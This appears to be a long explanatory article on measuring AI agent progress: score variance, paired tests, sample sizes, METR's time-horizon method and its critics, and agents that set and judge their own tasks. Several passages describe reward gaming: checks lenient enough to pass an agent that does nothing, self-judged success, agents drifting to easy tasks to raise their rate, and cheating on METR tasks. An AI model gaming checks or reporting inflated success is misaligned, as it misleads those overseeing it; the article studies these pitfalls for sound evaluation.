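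The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, the coding model DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in a simple scaffold the researchers wrote. If two teams each publish a single run, a lead of two or three points may be luck. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

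Scores varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to 0, which should make a model pick the most likely token every time and repeat itself exactly. Small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can still change a token. In two trials of one task at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. In one trial it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed. Across the study, trials usually diverged within the first 1% of their length.

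Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent performs. In the simple scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at its normal temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. It makes more sense to test the agent at the setting customers will use and average over several trials.

Bjarnason and colleagues also show that an average success rate doesn't measure how consistently an agent solves each task. Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of tasks on average in the simple scaffold. Its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%, so it solved about half the tasks consistently and another quarter only some of the time.

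These results understate the total uncertainty because every run used the same 500 tasks. They may also overstate the randomness of today's best agents, because no combination in the study averaged above 64%, and an agent that passes nearly every task has less room to vary. However, even capable agents can be erratic on long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's partial-credit score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, even though the software started in the same state each time.

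### Comparing two versions of an agent

The company mainly wants to know whether the agent has improved since month 1. It could calculate a margin of error for each month separately and combine the two. With r = 0.6 in both months, the rise from 60% to 80% would be 20 percentage points, plus or minus about 15.

A paired comparison gives a smaller margin of error because both versions attempted the same tasks. The company subtracts each task's month-1 rate from its month-6 rate. If the agent passed a messy-records task in one of four trials in month 1 and two of four in month 6, the difference is 25 points, however hard the task is. The estimated gain is the average of the 50 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √50. If tasks that were hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.5 between their true rates, the margin falls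 from about 15 points to 11 without any extra trials.

When each version attempts each task only once, evaluators can use McNemar's test, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It ignores tasks with the same result both times and looks only at those that changed. Let a be the number of tasks that only the new version passed and b the number that only the old one passed. The test calculates

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

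and counts the difference as significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. Suppose the new version passes ten more of the 50 tasks than the old one. If it gained 12 and lost 2, the result is 81/14 = 5.8, which is significant. If it gained 20 and lost 10, the result is 81/30 = 2.7, which is not. The net gain is the same, but with so many changes in both directions, chance could more easily have produced it.

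Extra trials help a paired comparison more than they help a single score. Wang measured the uncertainty from the choice of questions and from the models' randomness across many pairs of models. Similar models usually do badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions. What remains is mostly the models' randomness, which averaging over trials reduces. In one of Wang's examples, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points with pairing and several answers per problem.

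Averaging repeated trials doesn't make up for having few tasks, though. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench because they reflect only variation between runs and ignore the choice of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks with three trials each, which gives 15 trials per agent but only five paired differences. One agent led by 0.054 on average, but its lead of 0.300 on a single task added 0.06 to that average. Over the other four tasks, it was slightly behind on average.

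### How many tasks are enough

Before running a comparison, the company can work out whether its test is large enough to detect the gain it hopes for. Let δ be that gain, ω² the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two versions, and w₁ and w₂ the values of w for each version. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is then

m = 7.84 × (ω² + w₁/n + w₂/n) / δ².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It corresponds to a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ. If both versions succeed about 80% of the time, with r = 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, then ω² = 0.096 and w₁ = w₂ = 0.064. The company would need roughly this many tasks:

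| Gain to detect | 1 trial per task | 4 trials per task | 16 trials per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 points | 700 | 400 | 330 |
| 3 points | 1,950 | 1,100 | 900 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. With its 50 tasks and four trials each, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 14 points, but it will often miss smaller gains. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't prove that the agent hasn't improved.

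In a different example, with no randomness in the answers, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gain. His stated assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, which lowers the answer to about 730. Few agent benchmarks are that large. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks is still reasonable for a new agent, because early changes often have large effects.

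Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes 9 complete runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. These run counts apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, and a gain detected there may not carry over to other software problems.

### Testing every month

Suppose the agent never improves, but the company compares it with the month-1 version every month and announces the first significant gain. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, and the same chance of showing a significant decline. Over 12 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false announcement is 1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26%. A fixed target has the same weakness, since an agent whose true rate is just below the target will probably reach it eventually if the company keeps testing.

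The first good result is also likely to be too high even when the agent has improved. The company stops testing and announces it because the score was unusually good that month, and part of that was probably luck. The same bias appears if evaluators keep adding trials to one evaluation until the result looks good.

The simplest remedy is to choose the date of the deciding test in advance and use the other months' results only for monitoring. If the company wants to be able to announce a gain in any of 12 months, it can divide the 5% error rate by 12 for each test. This raises the multiplier in the margin of error from 1.96 to about 2.87, so the margins grow by almost half.

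Evaluators can also use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every trial. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that any of these intervals excludes the true rate is at most 5%, so evaluators can check the results after each trial and stop at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to stop testing a model once the estimate is precise enough. The method suits repeated checks of one version of an agent. If the agent changes every month, its true rate may change too, so evaluators can't simply pool the months into one sequence.

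Whichever method it uses, the company should confirm a promising result with new trials before announcing it, and base the announcement on those trials alone. If it also writes new tasks for the confirmation, it can check whether the gain extends beyond the 50 tasks it has been using all year.

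## Following progress as tasks become too easy

Suppose that by month 9 the company's agent passes 96% of trials on the 50 predefined tasks. The test is close to saturation, the point at which an agent passes nearly everything and its score has almost no room to rise. If the agent keeps improving, the company can no longer measure the improvement with these tasks.

A test becomes less sensitive well before the success rate reaches 100%. When the agent went from 60% to 80%, its odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. If each later version multiplied the odds by the same factor, the success rate would go from 80% to 91%, then 97%, then 99%. These four equal improvements in odds would raise the success rate by 20, 11, 5 and 2 points, and on a 50-task test 2 points is one task. Faulty tasks also make up a growing share of the remaining failures.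 On CORE-Bench, correcting the grading removed most of Claude Opus 4.5's remaining failures.

Tasks quickly become too easy. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, already thought it difficult to create a durable benchmark. Replacing the easy tasks with harder ones makes new scores incomparable with old ones. If the month-9 agent passes 60% of the new tasks, the company's record will show 60%, 80%, 60%, as if the agent had lost everything it gained since month 1.

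### Capability suites and regression suites

The company can avoid part of the problem by keeping two sets of tasks. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so its scores have room to rise. A regression suite contains tasks the agent has mastered, so high scores are normal, and the company uses it to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. When the agent masters a capability task, the company can move it to the regression suite instead of deleting it.

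A regression suite needs an alarm threshold, because even a good agent fails now and then. Suppose the suite has 40 tasks with four trials each, and the agent normally passes 99% of trials. One or two failures in 160 trials are then normal. If the company investigates whenever there are five or more failures, it will have a false alarm about 2% of the time and will catch a drop to 95% about nine times in ten. These figures assume that failures are independent. Four failures on the same task are worth investigating even if the total stays below five.

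### Linking an old suite to a new one

To compare scores between two versions of the capability suite, the company needs some tasks that appear in both. Suppose it keeps 20 old tasks that the month-9 agent still sometimes fails and adds 30 harder ones. It already has the earlier agents' results on the 20 shared tasks.

| Agent (invented figures) | 20 shared tasks | 30 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 33% | 8% (estimated) |
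| Month 6 | 60% | 20% (estimated) |
| Month 9 | 90% | 60% |

On the shared tasks, the month-9 agent's odds of success are 9 and the month-6 agent's are 1.5, one sixth of that. On the new tasks, the month-9 agent's odds are 1.5. Dividing by six gives the month-6 agent odds of 0.25, or a success rate of 20%. The same calculation gives 8% for month 1, so the success rates on the new tasks are 8%, 20% and 60% for months 1, 6 and 9.

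The calculation assumes that the odds of two agents differ by the same factor on every task. Item-response theory, a family of statistical methods also used for school examinations, makes this assumption explicit. In its simplest form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where a is the agent's ability and d is the task's difficulty. A computer estimates every a and d together from the record of which agents passed which tasks, and the shared tasks put both suites on one scale. This also removes the need to treat all 20 shared tasks as equally hard. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar method to combine many benchmarks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

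The shared tasks and their graders have to stay exactly the same, and there have to be enough of these tasks. With 20 tasks, four trials each and the within-task correlation of 0.6 used earlier, the 90% rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the true rate were 79%, the month-6 estimate on the new tasks would be 37% instead of 20%. Tasks that every agent passes don't help, because they don't separate one agent from another. If the company can still run the month-6 agent, it should test that agent directly on the new tasks.

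### METR's time horizon

Ability and difficulty on such a scale have no natural unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR expresses both in units of time by measuring how long each task takes a person.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

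The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software looks for the values of h and b that make the whole record of passes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

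When t = h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. For other success rates, solving for t gives

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b).

An agent with h = 8 hours and b = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 8 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.79 hours, or about 48 minutes.

| Required success rate | Length of task (h = 8 hours, b = 0.6) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 14 seconds |

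These values are realistic. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two estimates imply a b of about 0.6.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The method works only where human time predicts success. With b = 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if this factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models.

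### Time Horizon 1.1

METR has already had to replace a task suite that was becoming too easy. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human time of 53 others and left 102 unchanged. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The longer tasks narrowed the uncertainty, with the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 going from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

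METR moved to a new harness, Inspect, at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. On the new tasks, the three models it tested in both harnesses had almost the same horizons in each, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the tasks and from chance.

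Progress since 2023 looked faster on the new suite, where the time horizon doubled every 131 days for models released in that period, compared with every 165 days on the old suite. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. For the whole period since 2019, it had to combine old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest, and the doubling time stayed at about 196 days.

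### Estimates near the top of the suite

Evaluators can't put an upper limit on an agent's ability without tasks that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite took a person more than 30 hours, so METR's estimates of 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, under two of its rules for handling cheating, were outside the range of the tasks.

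With so little data at the top, the result depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its method by removing a penalty on large values of b. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow and lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%.

METR then tried other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced its horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks. METR also changed the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a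 longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### The update of November 2026

Longer tasks are the obvious fix, but they are hard to make. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), a METR employee doubted that colleagues could write similar new software tasks fast enough to measure agents through the end of the year. Agents had already built imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

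On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title summarizes the result. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The earlier plot showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling about every four months, and the new one shows some capabilities still growing exponentially.

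Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and poor at designing new evaluations. A likely reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, which works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation, since the three measures on which it found faster progress also came mostly from programming and mathematics. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

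Another way to avoid saturation is to use a task with a graded score and no pass mark. METR tried this in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more than the person. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. An agent can't reach 100% on such a task, but these results come from a single project.

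### Objections and replies

Witkin, one of the time horizon's many critics, objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic. Software scores them automatically, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the agent never has to deal with anyone else. In METR's original study, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but METR accepts the general point. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and says that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

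Data from real work support both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A logistic curve through each pair of figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far shorter than METR's 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under its strictest rule, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, not much longer than METR's. The comparison is rough because each curve has only two points and the mix of tasks may have changed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the 80% horizon instead and finds that OpenAI's grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations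 of METR's chart predicted. Success also varied greatly by kind of work, with OpenAI's agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them.

Witkin's other main complaint is about the people who supplied the human times. METR recruited them largely through its employees' contacts, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. It also paid bonuses for speed, so the net effect on the times isn't clear. METR estimates that four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. It also says its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because the people it hires start each task without that knowledge, as a new employee would. The times can also go out of date. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that some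 tasks rely on websites that have changed since people attempted them.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too long and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the testers were consistently fast or slow. Giving the hardest tasks to the strongest people could still distort the trend by making the long tasks look shorter than they are, but nobody outside METR has the data to check whether this happened.

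In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes the 50% criterion because it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. He adds that the claim that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph is true only at 50%, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. METR replies that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. For the agent with an 8-hour horizon, the relevant tasks would last about 14 seconds. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels but has not measured them.

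An agent can also be consistent on many tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, never passed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A company can't use human time alone to identify the tasks GPT-5 always passes, since all of these tasks are about equally long.

METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, fitted it to 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look the same on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on unseen task families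 better than a straight line on all 12 measures they used.

METR had judged in March that a model of this sort was unlikely to move its estimates outside their confidence intervals, but it did for some AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the finding changes the older points on the chart more than the latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that it may become harder to measure. Difficulty has risen fairly steadily with human time from 30 minutes up to about a day, but it may not continue to do so for tasks that take people weeks. If the relationship flattens again, a small improvement in an agent could look like an enormous jump in its time horizon.

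## Success on tasks the agent sets itself

A self-generated task is one that the agent, or a model working with it, proposes for the agent to attempt. Writing test tasks by hand is slow, and METR already struggles to produce new ones as fast as agents improve. A model can propose hundreds with little effort.

Suppose the invented company's agent decides to remove duplicate entries from the customer list, does the work and records a success. What that success is worth depends on the answers to four questions:

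- Who proposed the task? It could be the agent, a second copy of the same model, or a different model.
- Who wrote the success check? A rule that no two entries may share an email address sounds reasonable, but an agent that deleted the whole list would pass.
- Who judged the trial? A program can run the check, or a model can look at the result and decide.
- Does the proposer gain anything from easy or hard tasks?

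In month 6 the agent had an 85% success rate on tasks it set itself. If it also wrote the checks and judged the results, that figure measures only how often it approved its own work.

Rewarding a task proposer whenever the agent succeeds encourages trivial tasks, while rewarding it whenever the agent fails encourages impossible ones. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method, asymmetric self-play, that rules out impossible tasks. One agent acts in the environment, and a second agent then tries to reach the same end state. The first agent is rewarded for doing things that are hard to imitate, but it can't set an unreachable goal because it has already reached the goal itself.

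### Why agents choose their own goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward that engineers define, such as points in a game. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the program also receives a goal, such as a position to reach, so it can learn to do many different things. Engineers usually choose these goals too. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, calls an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it generates both its own goals and its own learning signals. Voyager fits this definition loosely. It chose its tasks and judged its own success, but its designers specified in the prompt what sort of task to look for.

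Recent work gives more practical reasons for having agents set their own tasks. Zhou and colleagues want to avoid the expense of having people write every task and success check that an agent trains on. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, add that good human-made examples are scarce, and that a system more intelligent than people might learn little from tasks people write. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, focus on evaluation, because no single team could find everything a new model can and can't do.

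A set of training tasks is good enough if it improves the agent, even if a third of the tasks are broken. In an evaluation, those broken tasks would directly affect the score.

### Self-Challenging Agents

Zhou and colleagues use one model as both challenger and executor. The challenger explores an environment with the available tools and then writes a task, which the executor attempts. Exploring helps the challenger write tasks that fit the environment, for instance by looking up which orders a shop's database contains before asking the executor to return one.

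Every task has four parts, and all except the instruction are code:

1. an instruction in plain language
2. a verification function, which examines the final state of the environment and the executor's answer and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure
3. an example solution, which the function should accept
4. three failure cases, which the function should reject.

The system runs these parts against each other and discards any task that doesn't behave as it should. The filters removed most of the tasks proposed by the model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When Zhou and colleagues required only that the verification function run, 47.7% of proposals remained. Also requiring the example solution to pass reduced this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases reduced it to 5.2%.

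To check what each filter did, one of the researchers read 50 trials from each version of the method, all in τ-bench's retail environment. Without an example solution, many trials failed because the task was impossible, such as returning an order that didn't exist. Requiring a working solution removed many of those tasks but increased the number of false passes. Some verification functions were so lenient that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and this filter can't remove a function that accepts everything, because the example solution will pass too.

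A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Out of 1,000 proposals, 477 have a function that runs. If 5% of those functions, or 24, accept anything, all 24 pass the solution filter. Only 95 tasks pass that filter in total, so the share with lenient functions rises from 5% to 25%. The failure cases remove these tasks, because a function that accepts everything also accepts the wrong answers. With all the filters in place, the researcher found no false passes in 50 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

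The filters did not catch incomplete instructions. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order, but the verification function accepts only a particular one. Many trials still failed for reasons like this, and Zhou and colleagues did not solve the problem. A success rate on these tasks would therefore have understated the agent's ability.

The researchers trained the model on 800 of its own tasks, using the trials that passed its verification functions. They then measured its progress on predefined tasks from existing benchmarks in four environments, rather than on tasks it had set itself. For comparison, they trained the same model with an earlier method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), in which the model proposes tasks without exploring first and judges its own trials without a verification function.

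| Success on predefined tasks | Before training | After PAE | After Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, though more than 60% of the gain came from web browsing. Training on tasks the agent proposed and judged itself raised scores by less than a point on average and lowered them in two environments.

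The two methods differ in both the proposer and the judge, so this comparison doesn't show how much harm the self-judging did. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, attempt the tasks and trained the small model on all of the larger model's attempts, whether they passed or failed. The judge's verdicts therefore had no effect on training, and PAE came within about 2 points of Self-Challenging, compared with almost 11 points before. Self-judging probably caused a large part of PAE's original shortfall, although a stronger model may also have made better use of vague tasks.

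An agent can get better at the tasks it sets itself while barely improving, or even getting slightly worse, at predefined ones. In the calculation environment, with only 200 self-generated tasks, more training trials per task raised the model's success on those tasks but slightly lowered its success on the predefined ones. With 400 tasks the predefined score barely rose, and only with 800 did it improve steadily.

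### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues also use one model as both proposer and solver, but they reward it in both roles. The tasks are small programming puzzles, each with a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which the solver has to work out. For example, the program might return the largest number in a list, with the input [3, 9, 4] and the output 9. The solver may get the program and the input and have to predict the output. It may get the program and the output and have to find an input that produces it, in which case [9] would also be correct. Or it may get several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and have to write the program. In that case the system hides half of the examples from the solver to catch programs that merely list the visible answers.

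The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to produce the correct output, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. The system accepts a proposal if the program runs without errors, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output twice. The last check alone would have a 50% chance of missing a program that outputs a random coin flip, because both runs could give the same result.

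The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver attempts each task n times, and r is the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer then earns

1 − r if the solver succeeded at least once and failed at least once

0 if it always succeeded or always failed.

The formula gives higher rewards to harder tasks than the moderately difficult ones that Zhao and colleagues say are rewarded most. With eight attempts, a task that the solver passes once gets a reward of 0.875, while one that it passes four times gets 0.5. A very hard task is risky, though, because it gets no reward if all eight attempts fail.

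The best difficulty to aim for follows from the average reward. If the solver has a chance p of passing a task, the average of 1 − r is 1 − p. But with probability (1 − p)ⁿ every attempt fails and the proposer gets 0 instead of 1, so

average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent that proposes a task is rewarded with the share of n attempts that fail, or with zero if they all fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. With 8 attempts, the expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%. It is 0.50 at p = 50% and 0.29 at p = 5%. More attempts make harder tasks worthwhile, and with 16 attempts the best p is about 17%.

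If the proposer learned to set tasks at exactly its target difficulty, the solver would pass about 26% of its attempts throughout training, because the tasks would get harder as the solver improved. The success rate would then measure how well the proposer sets difficulty rather than how capable the solver is.

Zhao and colleagues, too, used predefined tests to show improvement. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on the average of its coding and mathematics scores. The best earlier model built on the same family, trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 1.8 points lower. The mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the training tasks were about code.

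Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The method did not always beat training on human-made examples, raising Llama-3.1-8B by 3.2 points compared with 4.5 for a rival method that used curated data. Llama also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found alarming, and filtering the tasks can't prevent this. All these tests are short problems with one answer, so they provide little evidence about performance on long agent tasks.

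### Using self-generated tasks as an evaluation

In Lu and colleagues' method, Automated Capability Discovery, one model acts as a scientist and proposes open-ended tasks to find surprising abilities and failures in a subject model, which may be another copy of itself. The researchers tried it on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and report that it revealed thousands of capabilities.

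A model also scores the answers. Lu and colleagues checked the scores against extensive surveys of people and found high agreement, but anyone reusing the method would still need the two error rates in the grading-error formula.

This approach is well suited to finding failures that evaluators hadn't thought to look for, since one convincing failure is useful whatever the other tasks were like. It is less suited to producing a success rate, which depends on the tasks the scientist chose.

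*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a method for training web agents that returns to checks written in code. Language models write tasks for artificial copies of websites, and each task comes with a validation program. In one example, the agent has to sort a list of apartments by price and give the name and price of the first. The program confirms that the task can run and later judges the agent from the state of the site, without human labels or a model's opinion. It always gives the same verdict on the same outcome, but that verdict can be wrong every time, for instance if the program sorts from the highest price when the instruction meant the lowest.

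The methods divide up the work as follows:

| Method | Who proposes | Who writes the check | Who judges | What the proposer aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-4 | Nobody | Another instance of GPT-4 | New tasks that are not too hard |
| PAE | The agent's own model | Nobody | The same model | Plausible tasks, with no reward |
| Self-Challenging | The agent's own model, after exploring | The same model, subject to filters | The verification function | Tasks that pass the filters, with no reward |
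| Absolute Zero | The agent's own model | Python computes the answer | Python | Tasks the solver rarely but sometimes passes |
| Automated Capability Discovery | A scientist model | Models | A model | Surprising abilities and failures |

### Why the success rate alone is ambiguous

Suppose the company's agent passes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. In month 1 it proposes equal numbers of each, so its success rate is

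0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.

By month 6 it has drifted towards easy tasks, which now make up nine in ten of its proposals:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%.

These are the two figures in the company's records. They look like a large improvement, but the agent has learned nothing.

Now suppose instead that the agent improves to 95% on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, and becomes more ambitious, so that eight in ten of its tasks are hard. Its success rate is then

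0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

A real improvement would appear as a gain of 2 points. With an even mix of tasks, the better agent would have scored 77.5%, a gain of 12.5 points, but the harder mix lowered its score by 10.5 points.

Depending on the mix of tasks each agent sets itself, the agent that learned nothing could have a success rate anywhere from 40% to 90%, and the improved agent anywhere from 60% to 95%. A rate between 60% and 90% is therefore consistent with either agent.

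Differences this large between kinds of task occur in practice. OpenAI's agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An agent with those rates would score 52% on an even mix of the two and 74% if nine in ten of its tasks were monitoring. If such an agent could choose its own tasks, its manager would learn little from its overall success rate.

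### Running old and new agents on the same tasks

The company can separate learning from a change in the mix by saving the tasks. It runs both versions of the agent on the tasks from both months. For the agent that improved and became more ambitious, the results would look like this:

| Success rate (invented figures) | Tasks proposed in month 1 | Tasks proposed in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Month-1 agent | 65% | 50% |
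| Month-6 agent | 77.5% | 67% |

The company's ordinary records contain only two of these cells, 65% for the old agent on its own tasks and 67% for the new agent on its own. The columns show the improvement, which is 12.5 points on the month-1 tasks and 17 on the month-6 tasks. The top row shows how much harder the tasks have become, since the old agent's success rate drops from 65% to 50%. For the agent that had learned nothing, both rows would be 65% and 85%.

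The table only works if the company can repeat each task. Once the agent has removed the duplicates from the customer list, nobody can attempt the task on the live list again. The company therefore has to save a copy of the environment with every proposal, along with the instruction, the success check and the version of the agent that proposed it.

Each agent may also have an advantage on its own tasks. The month-6 agent may have already solved some of the month-1 tasks and stored the solutions as skills, and it may have picked the month-6 tasks because they suit it. To control for stored solutions, the company can set aside a random share of each month's proposals, which the agent never attempts outside the test. To control for the choice of tasks, the company can add a third column of tasks that a different model proposed.

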